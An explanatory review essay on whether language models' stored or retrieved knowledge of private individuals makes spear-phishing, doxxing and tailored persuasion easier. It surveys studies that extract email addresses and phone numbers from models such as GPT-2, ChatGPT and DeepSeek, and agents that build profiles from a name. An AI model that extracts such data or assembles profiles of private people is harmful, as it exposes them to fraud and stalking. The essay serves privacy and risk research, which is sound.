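# Does what AI models know about private individuals make targeted manipulation easier?

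## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, much of which their developers copy from the public web. That text is full of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, from an email address to a hobby. Some of it concerns public figures, but a great deal concerns private individuals, meaning people who are not public figures and about whom little has been published. Models can sometimes reproduce such details, which has led to the worry that a fraudster, a stalker or a campaigner might use them to deceive, frighten or persuade the person they describe. It is hard to say whether models make this easier, because all of these people can also search the web, and so can most current chatbots.

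### Where a personal fact can come from

Ruth Abbott, an invented example, keeps the books at a plumbing supplier in a small town. She has never been in the news, she occasionally posts on a gardening forum, and her name appears on one page of her employer's website. Someone claiming to be the firm's payroll provider emails her, mentions the firm by name and asks her to confirm her details through a link. There are four ways the sender could have learned where she works.

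He may have asked a language model about her with web search switched off. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and knowledge in the weights is what the model can state without searching or reading documents. Researchers call it memorisation when a model can reproduce a particular passage or fact from its training data, and extraction when somebody gets the model to output it. Extraction seems unlikely to work for a person like Abbott. *LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026), a brief for the International Center for Law and Economics, a US think tank, reviews the research on memorisation and concludes that models are unlikely to reproduce one-off details about private individuals unless many web pages repeat them.

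The alternative is retrieval, which means finding a fact at the time of use, through web search or other tools. The sender could search for Abbott's name or have a model do it, and the staff page would provide enough information. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a model-driven agent that assembles a profile from little more than a name and an affiliation, for under three dollars. They call risks that come from a model's parameters endogenous and those that come from reading and combining outside material exogenous. They think research has focused too much on endogenous risks.

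A model can also infer a fact about a person, which here means working it out from other text or from base rates without having seen it stated. Chen and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which a blogger grumbles about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, complains about the price of "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The blogger doesn't state a city, sex or age, but a model can place the writer in Melbourne, where hook turns are a local peculiarity, and describe her as a woman between 45 and 50. Similarly, if Abbott once mentioned on her gardening forum the yearly stock count of copper fittings, and her town has one plumbing supplier, a model can infer who employs her.

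The sender may instead have known the details already, perhaps because he is a former colleague or bought a leaked customer file. In *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon*, Zhan, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in mainland China whose private details others had exposed online. One described an ex-partner whose contacts could buy a person's entire profile, including details of relatives, for a few thousand yuan. Others traced the leak to classmates or colleagues who had passed on screenshots of private chats.

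These routes are hard to tell apart from the outside. When a chatbot names Abbott's employer, the name may come from its training, a background search, a file the user uploaded, or a lucky guess. Stout makes the same point about apparent leaks in general. The cleanest way to separate the routes is a search ablation, which means running the same model with and without web search to isolate what search adds.

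### Three harms and the facts they need

The email to Abbott is an example of spear-phishing, which means sending a deceptive message written for a particular person to get a click, money or credentials from them. Spear-phishing relies on personalisation, which means fitting a message to facts about the person or group receiving it. A scammer wants to know Abbott's employer, her role and ideally the name of a colleague, and has little use for her opinions.

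In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested how much such details help. They asked 180 working adults in the United States to describe their jobs, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write simulated phishing emails from the answers, and showed each participant about eight of them. The least detailed emails mentioned only the workplace. The second level added the person's name and job title, the third added their duties, and the fourth added a coworker's name and a shared project. Participants said they would open the link in 31.9%, 36.4%, 36.3% and 43.0% of cases, respectively. Only the most detailed level differed clearly from the least detailed.

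These percentages are stated intentions from people who knew the emails were fake, so they don't measure how often people would click in a real inbox. They also don't show how much effect an employer's name has by itself, since every email contained it. More importantly, participants had typed in the useful facts, the coworker and the project, themselves. A fact of that sort about a bookkeeper in a small town is unlikely to be on any web page, let alone on enough pages for a model to memorise it.

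Wrong details made participants suspicious. Of the 329 remarks they made about personal detail, 109 counted against the message. One participant distrusted an email about lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans". This matters especially for knowledge stored in a model's weights, because a model with no record of Abbott may still generate a plausible employer for her. A scammer who trusts that answer will send a less convincing message than one who leaves the employer out.

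Harassers need different facts. A stalker wants details that lead to the person, such as an address, phone number, school or workplace. Harassment often takes the form of doxxing, which is publishing or handing over someone's private details against their wishes. Zhan and colleagues use the scholar Douglas's division of doxxing into three kinds: linking a real name to a pseudonym, revealing how to reach or find someone, and spreading intimate or discreditable material. In their interviews, attackers most often exposed real names, phone numbers, home addresses, identity numbers, and schools or workplaces, and several of these usually circulated together. The harm also spread to relatives. One man's business rival published the contact details of his parents, who could not stop answering the phone because they ran a business.

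The interviewed survivors' accounts suggest that attackers obtained the material in four ways: matching usernames and photos across platforms, digging through old posts, getting it from acquaintances or institutions, and buying it from grey-market data sellers. None of these relies on the training data of a language model. The list gives some indication of what attackers use, but it may not be complete or representative, because the survivors could report only what they had pieced together and China's real-name registration makes fragments of information easier to link than in many other countries.

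Tailored persuasion is the attempt to change what somebody believes or does with a message that fits their outlook. The persuader may be honest; campaigns and advertisers do this every day. He wants to know Abbott's values and attitudes, such as whether she cares more about taxes or the local hospital, and has no use for her address. People seldom state their values and attitudes publicly, so he will mostly have to infer them. He may not even need her name, because a message written for rural women in their fifties reaches her too. A filter that removes facts about individuals will not remove what a model has learned about such groups.

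The harms also differ in how accurate the information must be. A persuader can work with a rough guess, but a stalker needs the exact address. So a finding that a model gets some personal facts approximately right may matter a good deal for persuasion but hardly at all for stalking.

### What the weights add

Suppose that a model does have the name of Abbott's employer in its weights. Whether she would be safer if the developer had removed it depends on what the sender would have done instead. The question is therefore a counterfactual one about what the weights add to everything else an attacker has.

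People who study AI risk use the term marginal risk for the risk a model adds to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out a framework for measuring it in open models, whose weights anyone can download, and includes spear-phishing as an example. Under this framework, an analyst should name the threat and establish how large it already is and what defences exist before asking what the model adds. Much writing on misuse skips the last step. The paper applies the framework to a 2023 study by Hazell of AI-written spear-phishing and finds no evidence of marginal risk in it, but stresses that this does not make the study wrong.

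*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the policy research institute GovAI, reports that AI companies increasingly assess their own models in this way, and considers the approach sensible in general. The result depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. The right baseline for stored personal knowledge is a post-AI one, in which the attacker still has a capable model that writes fluently and searches the web, but its weights hold nothing about private individuals. A comparison with a world without AI would give a larger difference, but most of it would come from abilities that no data filter removes.

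Crime statistics cannot answer the question directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that reported incidents of AI-enabled crime are rising, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity are limited, so it is difficult to assess how much AI adds to the overall risk. The alternative is to break the question into parts that experiments can measure.

Let *b* be the chance that a generic message succeeds, and let *g* be the increase in that chance when the message is personalised with a usable fact, so that a personalised message succeeds with chance *b* + *g*. Let *w* be the chance that the model's weights supply such a fact and *r* the chance that retrieval supplies one. Before filtering, the attacker lacks a usable fact only if both sources fail. After a perfect filter, retrieval is the attacker's only source.

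Success before filtering = *b* + *g* × [1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)]

Success after filtering = *b* + *g* × *r*

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives:

**Reduction in success from filtering = *g* × *w* × (1 − *r*)**

Filtering has no benefit unless personalisation works, the model's weights contain the fact, and a search would not have found it.

The derivation assumes that a fact's presence in the weights is independent of whether a search can find it. This is almost certainly false, because models memorise facts that the web repeats, and those facts are easy to find by searching. Stout observes that the people most exposed to extraction tend to be those with large digital footprints, such as academics and journalists. If the two sources overlap in this way, the facts in the weights are easier than average to find by searching, and the formula overstates the benefit of filtering.

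Pages that disappear after a model has trained on them are an exception. Chen and colleagues report that AI services sometimes went on showing profiles, including phone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts, and they attribute this to the models' "latent memory". These services combine models with search, so a stored copy of the page would also explain it. But if a fact survives only in the weights, *r* is zero for that fact and filtering has its full benefit.

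The formula omits both inference and the data an attacker already holds. Including either would multiply the result by another factor of at most one, so this omission, too, makes filtering look better than it is.

The terms also vary with the harm and the attacker. Because *g* is a difference, not a ratio, a doubled click rate can still mean a small *g* if generic messages hardly ever work. Stalking has almost no generic version, so the target's address may account for nearly all of an attack's success. *r* depends on effort, and a patient attacker with one target would do better than a quick automatic search. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a trial on members of a university, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran such a search on each person's email address, read only the first five results, and had public information to work with for 3,310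 of 7,741 people.

Counting this way can make each source look harmless because the other also supplies the fact. The same reasoning applied to search gives *g* × *r* × (1 − *w*). If both sources were certain to supply the fact, removing either one alone would achieve nothing, while removing both would eliminate all of *g*. A low marginal value for filtering is therefore a reason to deal with search as well, not proof that the weights are harmless.

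### Three answers on offer

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) urge developers to filter and anonymise training data aggressively, which amounts to pushing *w* towards zero. Their evidence comes from Pythia, a family of small open research models. When given the text that came before each of 483 personal details, the largest model they tested reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly. The details were email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which they chose because these are high-risk and can often identify one person. The filter they built finds these strings by their regular formats, since tools that use a model to spot personal data are too slow for billions of words. The names of employers and colleagues have no such format, so the filter would do more against a harasser looking for a phone number than against the man who wrote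 to Ruth Abbott.

In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue that the field focuses on the wrong problems. They sort privacy incidents involving language models into five types, and they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to classify 1,322 AI privacy papers from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 by the type each one addresses.

| Incident type | What happens | Share of papers |
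|---|---|---|
| Training data leakage | A model outputs text from its training set | 48.4% |
| Direct chat leakage | A provider exposes users' conversations, through a breach or through terms the users did not understand | 43.6% |
| Indirect attribute inference | A model deduces facts such as age or location from ordinary text or photos | 5.8% |
| Indirect chat and context leakage | A model acting as an agent passes on users' messages or retrieved documents | 2.0% |
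| Direct attribute aggregation | A model with search gathers scattered public facts about a person | 0.2% |

They regard aggregation as one of the most pressing threats, and it accounts for about three papers. In their example, ChatGPT's deep research mode, which reads many web pages and writes up what it finds, found the name of somebody's cat in a comment in a page's code. Pet names are a common answer to password-recovery questions. They call word-for-word leakage of pre-training data overrated, but they consider memorisation a real danger in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts, often from users.

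The count measures attention and cannot by itself show that the attention is misplaced. The period it covers begins years before search agents of this kind existed, and its largest category includes a lot of general work on machine learning, including work on differential privacy, a training guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the resulting model. The argument about danger therefore needs separate support. In terms of the formula, the argument is that *r* is high and rising and inference fills many of the gaps, so filtering the weights helps little.

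Stout would leave the weights alone and act on what models output and what people do with it. He reads the evidence as showing that memorisation of personal information is atypical, and US privacy law mostly attaches liability to disclosure or misuse anyway. But he counts only word-for-word or near word-for-word copying as memorisation, and he grants that a model can disclose a fact about someone without copying any text. A paraphrase that names Abbott's employer is just as useful to the scammer. His proposal has an advantage over filtering, because a model that declines to profile a private individual withholds the fact whether it would have come from training or from a search, but the attacker can still use a search engine himself.

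## Attempts to extract personal data from trained models

Filtering a model's training data can protect Ruth Abbott only if the model would otherwise have stored something about her and somebody could extract it. Researchers have been testing both conditions since 2020, mostly with email addresses and phone numbers, because a program can check whether these exactly match the training text.

### How a passage becomes reproducible

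During training, a model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. General patterns are enough to predict most text. After thousands of invoices, a model will predict "days" after "payment is due within thirty" without having stored any particular invoice. But no general pattern predicts the last four digits of a phone number, so the model can get better at predicting them only if its weights store something specific to that passage. One adjustment is usually too small for this, and later adjustments for other text can undo it.

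Repetition therefore makes memorization more likely, because each copy pushes the weights in the same direction. A larger model can also store more of these details. Giving the model more of the preceding text helps too, since a few words may fit many pages while several sentences usually fit only one. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured all three effects. It counted a string as extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model, given the *k* tokens that preceded the string in the training data, continues with exactly that string. For instance, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", the model passes if it continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789".

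They ran this test on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The test passages came from the Pile, the public text collection used to train GPT-Neo. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. These shares are high because the researchers chose many passages that the Pile repeats. They estimate that the model memorised at least 1% of the Pile as a whole. To check whether the larger models were just better at guessing, they gave the same passages to GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with different training data. It completed about 6%, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

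A passage repeated on many pages may also be simple and easy to predict, so studies of natural text cannot fully separate the effect of repetition on memorisation from that of simplicity. To avoid this problem, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted biographies built from a template into the training data, each between 0 and 256 times. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The larger models memorised biographies with fewer copies. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set, so memorisation depends on how often a passage appears relative to the rest of the data. In a further set of 1-billion-parameter models, biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training were no longer memorised by the end.

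Success with the biographies also depended heavily on how much the questioner already knew. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model with the smaller training set almost always identified a missing detail if the prompt supplied most of the rest, but its accuracy fell sharply if the prompt gave only the name. When biographies were repeated many times, a model trained on paraphrased versions did better on name-only questions than one trained on identical copies. Someone described in different words on many pages is therefore probably more exposed to questions by name than someone whose single page has been copied to many sites.

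Abbott's name is on a single staff page. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times as many as the largest Hubble models, and a training set that large makes a model less likely to memorize any one page. But bigger models also need fewer copies of a text to memorize it, so a commercial model's size raises her risk.

The number of times a personal detail is repeated in the training data only roughly predicts whether a model will reveal it. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in which personal details its fine-tuned models memorised and gave out. Similar training data can also matter. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found that a model may start to produce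 an email address after further training on other addresses with similar spelling.

### What counts as memorisation

A model might produce Abbott's phone number in response to quite different prompts, and who could use the answer depends on the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines three forms of memorisation based on the prompt. Suppose the staff page reads "Questions about an invoice? Call Ruth Abbott on 555-0142."

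- Verbatim memorisation means that the model supplies the personal data when it receives the exact words that precede them in the training text. Given everything in that line up to "on", it adds 555-0142.
- Associative memorisation means that the model supplies the data from the owner's name or other facts about her, in wording of the questioner's own. Somebody asks for Ruth Abbott's phone number and gets it.
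- Extractable memorisation means that the data turn up in answer to a general request that identifies nobody. Somebody asks for a list of phone numbers, and 555-0142 is on it.

The last term is narrower than "extraction", which covers all of these cases. It also conflicts with how Carlini and colleagues use "extractable", which describes strings that count as verbatim memorisation in this scheme.

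### Early extraction studies

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples. They picked out 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed 604, using web searches and OpenAI's access to the training data. Among these, 46 were non-news samples that named individuals, and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. Some of the memorised text had since disappeared from its original web page. Filtering could have its full benefit in this exceptional case, although Google still held cached copies of the pages at the time.

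The researchers could not choose whose details GPT-2 would produce, so their method was of little use against a particular person. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) tested whether an attacker could get a chosen person's email address. It used 3,238 pairs of names and addresses from the Enron corpus, a collection of about 600,000 emails from the failed energy company. A US regulator had made the emails public, and they form part of the Pile. Given the 200 tokens before an address, the largest GPT-Neo model tested, with 2.7 billion parameters, got 285 addresses right, or 8.8%. Given only the owner's name, it got 40 right with the most successful wording and 1 with a plain question.

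Even these numbers overstate how well the model recalled addresses, because all but 42 of the 285 addresses followed a standard format, such as first name, dot, surname. The model did much better when the prompt also gave the part after the @ sign, but a simple rule that built addresses from names beat it in nearly every comparison.

Huang and colleagues also pointed out that the 8.8% has little practical value to an attacker. He cannot get the preceding words for his prompt if the training text is private, and if it is public, he has to find the passage first and can then read the address there. They concluded that the models memorised addresses but were weak at associating them with their owners, but warned that larger models might do better. A follow-up, *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), found the same weakness with email addresses in models that handled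 common-sense associations well.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) then extended the finding to a commercial product in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct training passages from ChatGPT, and 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal data.

Developers' own measurements can look far more reassuring. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, states that the models reproduced fewer than 0.1% of test passages. An automatic detector found no highly sensitive personal information in the memorised data, and less sensitive kinds in 0.00026% of it. Google had taken steps during training to keep personal data out, but its test also differed from the earlier one, so comparing the percentages does not show how much safer one model is than the other.

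### Two conflicting measurements

Subramani and colleagues tested whether Pythia models had memorised personal details verbatim from the Pile. They checked by hand 1,750 strings that pattern-matching tools had flagged in the dataset, and kept the genuine ones. They then prompted the models with up to 80 of the tokens preceding each detail. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of 483 details, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%.

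The largest model reproduced 19.6% of the email addresses and 14.2% of the IP addresses, but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers, depending on whether they included a country code. That is about six of some 140 phone numbers, and the phone results show no clear trend with model size. An IP address identifies a connection or a server, and often does not identify a particular person.

The high rate for email addresses could mean that models either stored or inferred them. An address often consists of its owner's name and her employer's, and both may well appear in the 80 tokens before it, so a model could infer the address by combining them, without having stored it. Luo and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations.

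Researchers tested whether open multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters would reproduce contact details from the public web collection used to train them. The sample covered 32 languages and included nearly 49,000 email addresses. Given the 100 tokens of text before each contact detail, the 13-billion-parameter model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

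They then measured how much of each answer the prompt had already given away. Their overlap score ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation, and it drops endings such as ".com". It takes the longest unbroken run of characters that the prompt shares with the part of the address before the @ sign, does the same for the part after it, and divides by the total length:

**Overlap = (longest shared run before the @ + longest shared run after the @) ÷ (characters in both parts)**

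Suppose that the prompt is "Ruth Abbott keeps the books at Brackwell Plumbing", and consider three invented addresses:

| Address | Shared before the @ | Shared after the @ | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ruth.abbott@brackwellplumbing.example | 10 of 10 | 17 of 17 | 27/27 = 1.00 |
| wren47@brackwellplumbing.example | 1 of 6 | 17 of 17 | 18/23 = 0.78 |
| wren47@mailbox.example | 1 of 6 | 2 of 7 | 3/13 = 0.23 |

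Anyone who has the prompt could guess the first address. If a model produced the last one, it would almost certainly have memorised it.

The email addresses that the 13-billion-parameter model got right had an average overlap of 0.90 with their prompts, against 0.50 for those it got wrong. When Luo and colleagues counted only addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate dropped to nearly zero. Phone numbers followed the same pattern. Many of the correct answers came from prompts that already contained a fax number or neighbouring extension one or two digits away from the answer. A few exceptions may be real memorisation, including a Belarusian email address that shared nothing with its prompt.

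Asking by name produced even less, with the same model giving the right email address in 0.06% of attempts and the right phone number in fewer than 0.01%. Most of the correct email addresses were Gmail accounts that closely followed the owner's name. Requests that named nobody yielded 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, but the output often consisted of generic contacts, such as addresses beginning with "info".

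The second row of the table shows a weakness in the overlap score. Nobody could guess "wren47" from the prompt, but the long company name raises the score to 0.78, so a cut-off of 0.5 would exclude a real case of memorisation. A model may also have memorised an address that is guessable. When the overlap is high, a correct answer is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, but it doesn't prove that the model guessed.

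A comparison with unseen data gives stronger evidence that the model is guessing addresses. Luo and colleagues collected 16,826 further examples and removed any whose email addresses appeared in the training data. Success rose with overlap in almost the same way for these as for the training examples. If the model does about as well on addresses that were not in its training data, memorisation cannot explain most of its successes. The distinction matters in practice for Abbott, because a scammer who knows her name and employer can try the obvious address without any model.

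This explains part of the disagreement between the two papers. Subramani and colleagues count every exact match as memorisation, whereas Luo and colleagues discount matches that the prompt made easy. But even before any discount, the rates for email addresses differ by a factor of about 18. Language doesn't obviously explain this, since the multilingual model got only 21 of 2,000 addresses right in English. The remaining gap must come from the models and the samples. Pythia was trained on an English collection that includes the Enron emails, while the other model's capacity was spread over 61 languages. Subramani and colleagues also drew equally on five kinds of source, including dialogue and academic text, whereas Luo and colleagues used pages that list a person's name, email address and phone number together. Differences in how often these sources repeat the same data could account for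 much of the gap, but neither result establishes that.

Both papers leave the spear-phishing question largely open. Their largest models are small by current standards. They cover contact details, while the man who wrote to Abbott needed the name of her employer, which may appear on thousands of pages that don't mention her. Their main tests also give the model the preceding text, so Huang and colleagues' objection that an attacker with that text usually has the answer too applies to both.

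### Larger models and further training

A result on much larger models is less reassuring. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested three chat models with up to 671 billion parameters on the email addresses of 200 Enron employees. They asked for each employee's address by name, using several wordings and repeated attempts. To limit guessing, they had first removed every address that matched one of six common formats, such as firstname.surname.

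They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts an answer, a program scores it against the correct one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training set contained 1,052 factual questions about obscure subjects and no email addresses. Afterwards, they repeated the test and also asked the models, without naming anybody, to list any Enron addresses they could.

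| Model | Parameters | Found by name, before | Found by name, after | Real addresses listed, before | Real addresses listed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 5.0% | 13.5% | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 15.5% | 37.0% | 50 | 83 |

Since the extra training had contained no addresses, the models must have had the information already, or enough of it to guess well. Zhang and Mireshghallah argue that the models already had it. They had also asked for the addresses of 100 invented employees, and the models never produced one. About 82% of the addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 listed were real, both before and after the training. Checking that addresses are real is essential because a model can easily make up a plausible one. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) likewise counts an Enron address as a leak only if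 it appears in both the original emails and the Pile. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 8.78% of requests both before and after the training, so it had not simply become more willing to answer.

The controls do not fully rule out guessing. The six formats omit others that a model could work out from a name, such as surname followed by initial. The invented employees' addresses contained two-digit numbers, which made them much harder to guess than addresses in that format. Zhang and Mireshghallah also report each model's results from the point in training where it recovered the most addresses, which tends to exaggerate the gain. Although they describe the training questions as free of personal data, their sample question asks for a named person's birthday. Such training may have rewarded the models for supplying facts about individuals, which would make it less surprising that they also supplied email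 addresses.

Even before any extra training, DeepSeek-V3.1 recovered 15.5% of the addresses from names, with the most common address formats excluded. Luo and colleagues' largest model recovered only 0.06%, with guessable addresses included. The weak association between names and addresses that Huang and colleagues found in 2022 therefore does not hold for all larger models. Size may not be the only reason for the difference, because the three models also differ in design and training data, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had several attempts at each address.

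In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that further training also made links between names and email addresses easier to recover in smaller models, of up to 4 billion parameters. A control comparison showed a gain only where the model had already been trained on those links. An attacker would need to be able to retrain the model, not just type questions into a chatbot. But developers routinely use reinforcement learning to improve their models, and in doing so they could accidentally make stored personal data easier to extract. Zhang and Mireshghallah note that checks on general ability and refusals would not reveal this.

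Enron's employees were mostly private individuals, but they are a poor comparison for Abbott, whose details appear on one page. A regulator published the employees' correspondence in bulk, researchers have copied and analysed it for more than twenty years, and a single address can recur across many messages. The high recovery rates show that a large model can retain details about an obscure person if the text about them has circulated widely enough. They provide little evidence about people whom the web mentions once. Audits that query deployed models about ordinary names test that case more directly.

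## What deployed models say about ordinary people when given a name

Ruth Abbott could ask a chatbot about herself, but she would learn little from one answer, because a different wording might produce a different answer and a correct answer might be a lucky guess. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) built a tool that asks a model the same question roughly 100 times and measures how much the answers agree. They then had 303 EU residents try it on their own names. These people are more like Abbott than the Enron employees are.

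### From a name to a score

The tool adapts WikiMem, a method from Staufer's *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025). WikiMem splits a personal fact into a person, a property and a value, such as Ruth Abbott, occupation and bookkeeper. It puts these into a sentence, replaces the true value with each of 100 others, such as "nurse" or "carpenter", and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each version. If the version with the true value is the most probable, WikiMem counts the fact as memorised for that wording.

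A model might favour "bookkeeper" merely because it is a common job, or because it suits a name like Ruth Abbott. WikiMem therefore repeats the comparison with "this person" in place of the name, and again with scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". Staufer gives the second correction full weight. The "this person" terms then cancel out, which leaves a simple score for each value:

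**Score = log-probability with the real name − average log-probability with the scrambled names**

A high score means that the exact name, not just its general look, makes the value more likely. The correction is imperfect because "Enaj" no longer looks like a woman's name, so it can't cancel out a guess that Jane Doe is a woman.

Staufer's test covered five basic properties, such as occupation and place of birth, for 200 people with entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, ranked a true value first in 38.8% of attempts for the well-known half and 22.4% for the lesser-known half. Abbott has no Wikidata entry, so even the lower figure is probably too high for her.

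Commercial chat services do not let outsiders score arbitrary sentences in this way, so Staufer and Morehouse used a completion task. Each participant picks three of 50 properties and types in the true values, and the tool sends the model only the first two characters of each value. If Abbott chose eye colour and typed "blue", the model would receive unfinished sentences such as "Ruth Abbott's eye colour is bl", with an instruction to correct the last word. It would also receive the same sentences with "bl" replaced by each of 20 random pairs of letters. Five wordings with 21 endings each make 105 queries for one fact.

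The tool bases 95% of its ranking on how often each answer occurs. The other 5% depends on the probability the model gave each answer, minus the probability it gave that answer when the word "Person" replaced the name. The later paper describes no correction for similar names. The tool also reports a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is either the leading answer's share of the total support or a measure of how uneven the spread of answers is, whichever is larger. The score therefore measures how much the answers agree with one another, and answers that agree can still be wrong.

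### Public figures and invented names

Before recruiting anyone, Staufer and Morehouse tried the method on three small open models and five commercial ones, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-3. They used 100 public figures for each property, and 100 invented names they had checked against web searches.

Confidence was generally higher for the public figures than for the invented people, as expected if the models had stored something about the public figures. But queries about invented people could not include the first two letters of the true answer, because there was none, and this difference may account for part of the gap.

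Accuracy varied widely by type of fact, even for people with long Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o's answers were right 99% of the time on sex or gender, compared with 61% on occupation and 37% on employer. Models also gave some wrong answers with high confidence. They tended to answer "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number. GPT-4o's average confidence on phone numbers was 0.83, although only 16% of its answers were right.

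Dates of birth look like the clearest case of real memory, and models very probably do store many public figures' birthdays. GPT-4o scored 83% on dates of birth, while Staufer and Morehouse put the chance of guessing a full date at less than one in 35,000. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 83% is not a count of exact matches. The scoring accepted any answer that a language-similarity measure rated close enough to the truth, and such a measure can rate two different dates as very similar.

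### What GPT-4o got right about 303 people

The researchers recruited the participants from 19 EU countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their average age was 33, and 62% were men. The researchers used only GPT-4o to limit costs. Participants themselves judged the leading answer correct in 45% of cases.

That average depends on what people chose to ask. The table lists some of the facts separately. Its last column gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying success rates compatible with each count.

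| Fact | Correct answers | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 101 of 107 | 94% | 88–98% |
| Sexual orientation | 51 of 61 | 84% | 72–92% |
| Native language | 43 of 56 | 77% | 64–87% |
| Eye colour | 39 of 54 | 72% | 58–84% |
| Residence | 7 of 24 | 29% | 13–51% |
| Employer | 1 of 7 | 14% | 0–58% |
| Occupation | 2 of 30 | 7% | 1–22% |
| Date of birth | 2 of 44 | 5% | 1–15% |
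| Phone number | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0–60% |

GPT-4o did badly on nearly everything that the man who emailed Abbott would have wanted to know. It named the right occupation for 2 people in 30 and the right employer for 1 in 7. It would have been little more useful to a stalker. It got residence right in 7 of 24 cases, and because the tool asked for answers of a word or so, a correct answer would usually be a town or country, not a street address. It got political ideology, which might interest a persuader, right in 3 of 16 cases.

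Some of these samples are too small to support a firm conclusion. If GPT-4o could give the correct phone number for one person in three, it would still fail on four people in a row about a fifth of the time. The true success rate for employers could be anywhere from almost zero to more than half. Only the samples for occupation and date of birth are large enough to rule out a high success rate.

The design may also have made the model look worse than it is. Staufer and Morehouse report that the instruction to correct the last word often cut longer answers down to a single word. This puts formatted dates and names like "Harvard University" at a disadvantage, and would do the same to an employer called Brackwell Plumbing.

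### How much of this is knowledge

One of the 50 properties was the number of people the participant had killed. GPT-4o got it right in 7 of 8 cases, a higher rate than for native language. The answer is almost always zero, so a program with no information about the participants could have done as well.

The same problem affects less absurd questions. The base rate of an answer is the share of people for whom it is true. If nine in ten people in a group are heterosexual, someone who always gives that answer will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about any of them. Accuracy is evidence of stored knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds what a stranger could achieve by guessing from the name alone.

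A stranger can guess a lot from a name, since most first names indicate a gender and many surnames suggest a country and hence a language. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a way to predict nationality by having a model recall famous people with the same or a similar name. In the EU study, participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background rated 50.3% of answers correct, compared with 28.4% among those who thought it did not.

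The results for rare names also suggest that GPT-4o was not remembering individuals. If it were, it should have done better with people who have unusual names, because it would be less likely to confuse them with other people. But participants with rare names reported 45.6% accuracy, slightly below the 50.0% reported by those with common names.

Staufer and Morehouse accept that inference from names explains part of their results, but they argue that it doesn't explain all of them. Their first piece of evidence is that GPT-4o stayed fairly accurate for participants with less common traits, namely those who had blue eyes and those who were gay or lesbian. If it had always given the majority answer, such as brown eyes, it would have been wrong about all of these participants. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and some of the groups were very small.

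This is evidence against the crudest kind of guessing, but it does not show that the model had any information about the individuals, because blue eyes are a sensible guess for someone with a Scandinavian name. The two-letter hint is a more serious problem. Every random pair contained at least one vowel, whereas "blue", "brown", "green" and "grey" all begin with two consonants. So the only sentences ending in "bl" came from a participant's own answer, and a model that completes "bl" as an eye colour will produce "blue" whoever the person is.

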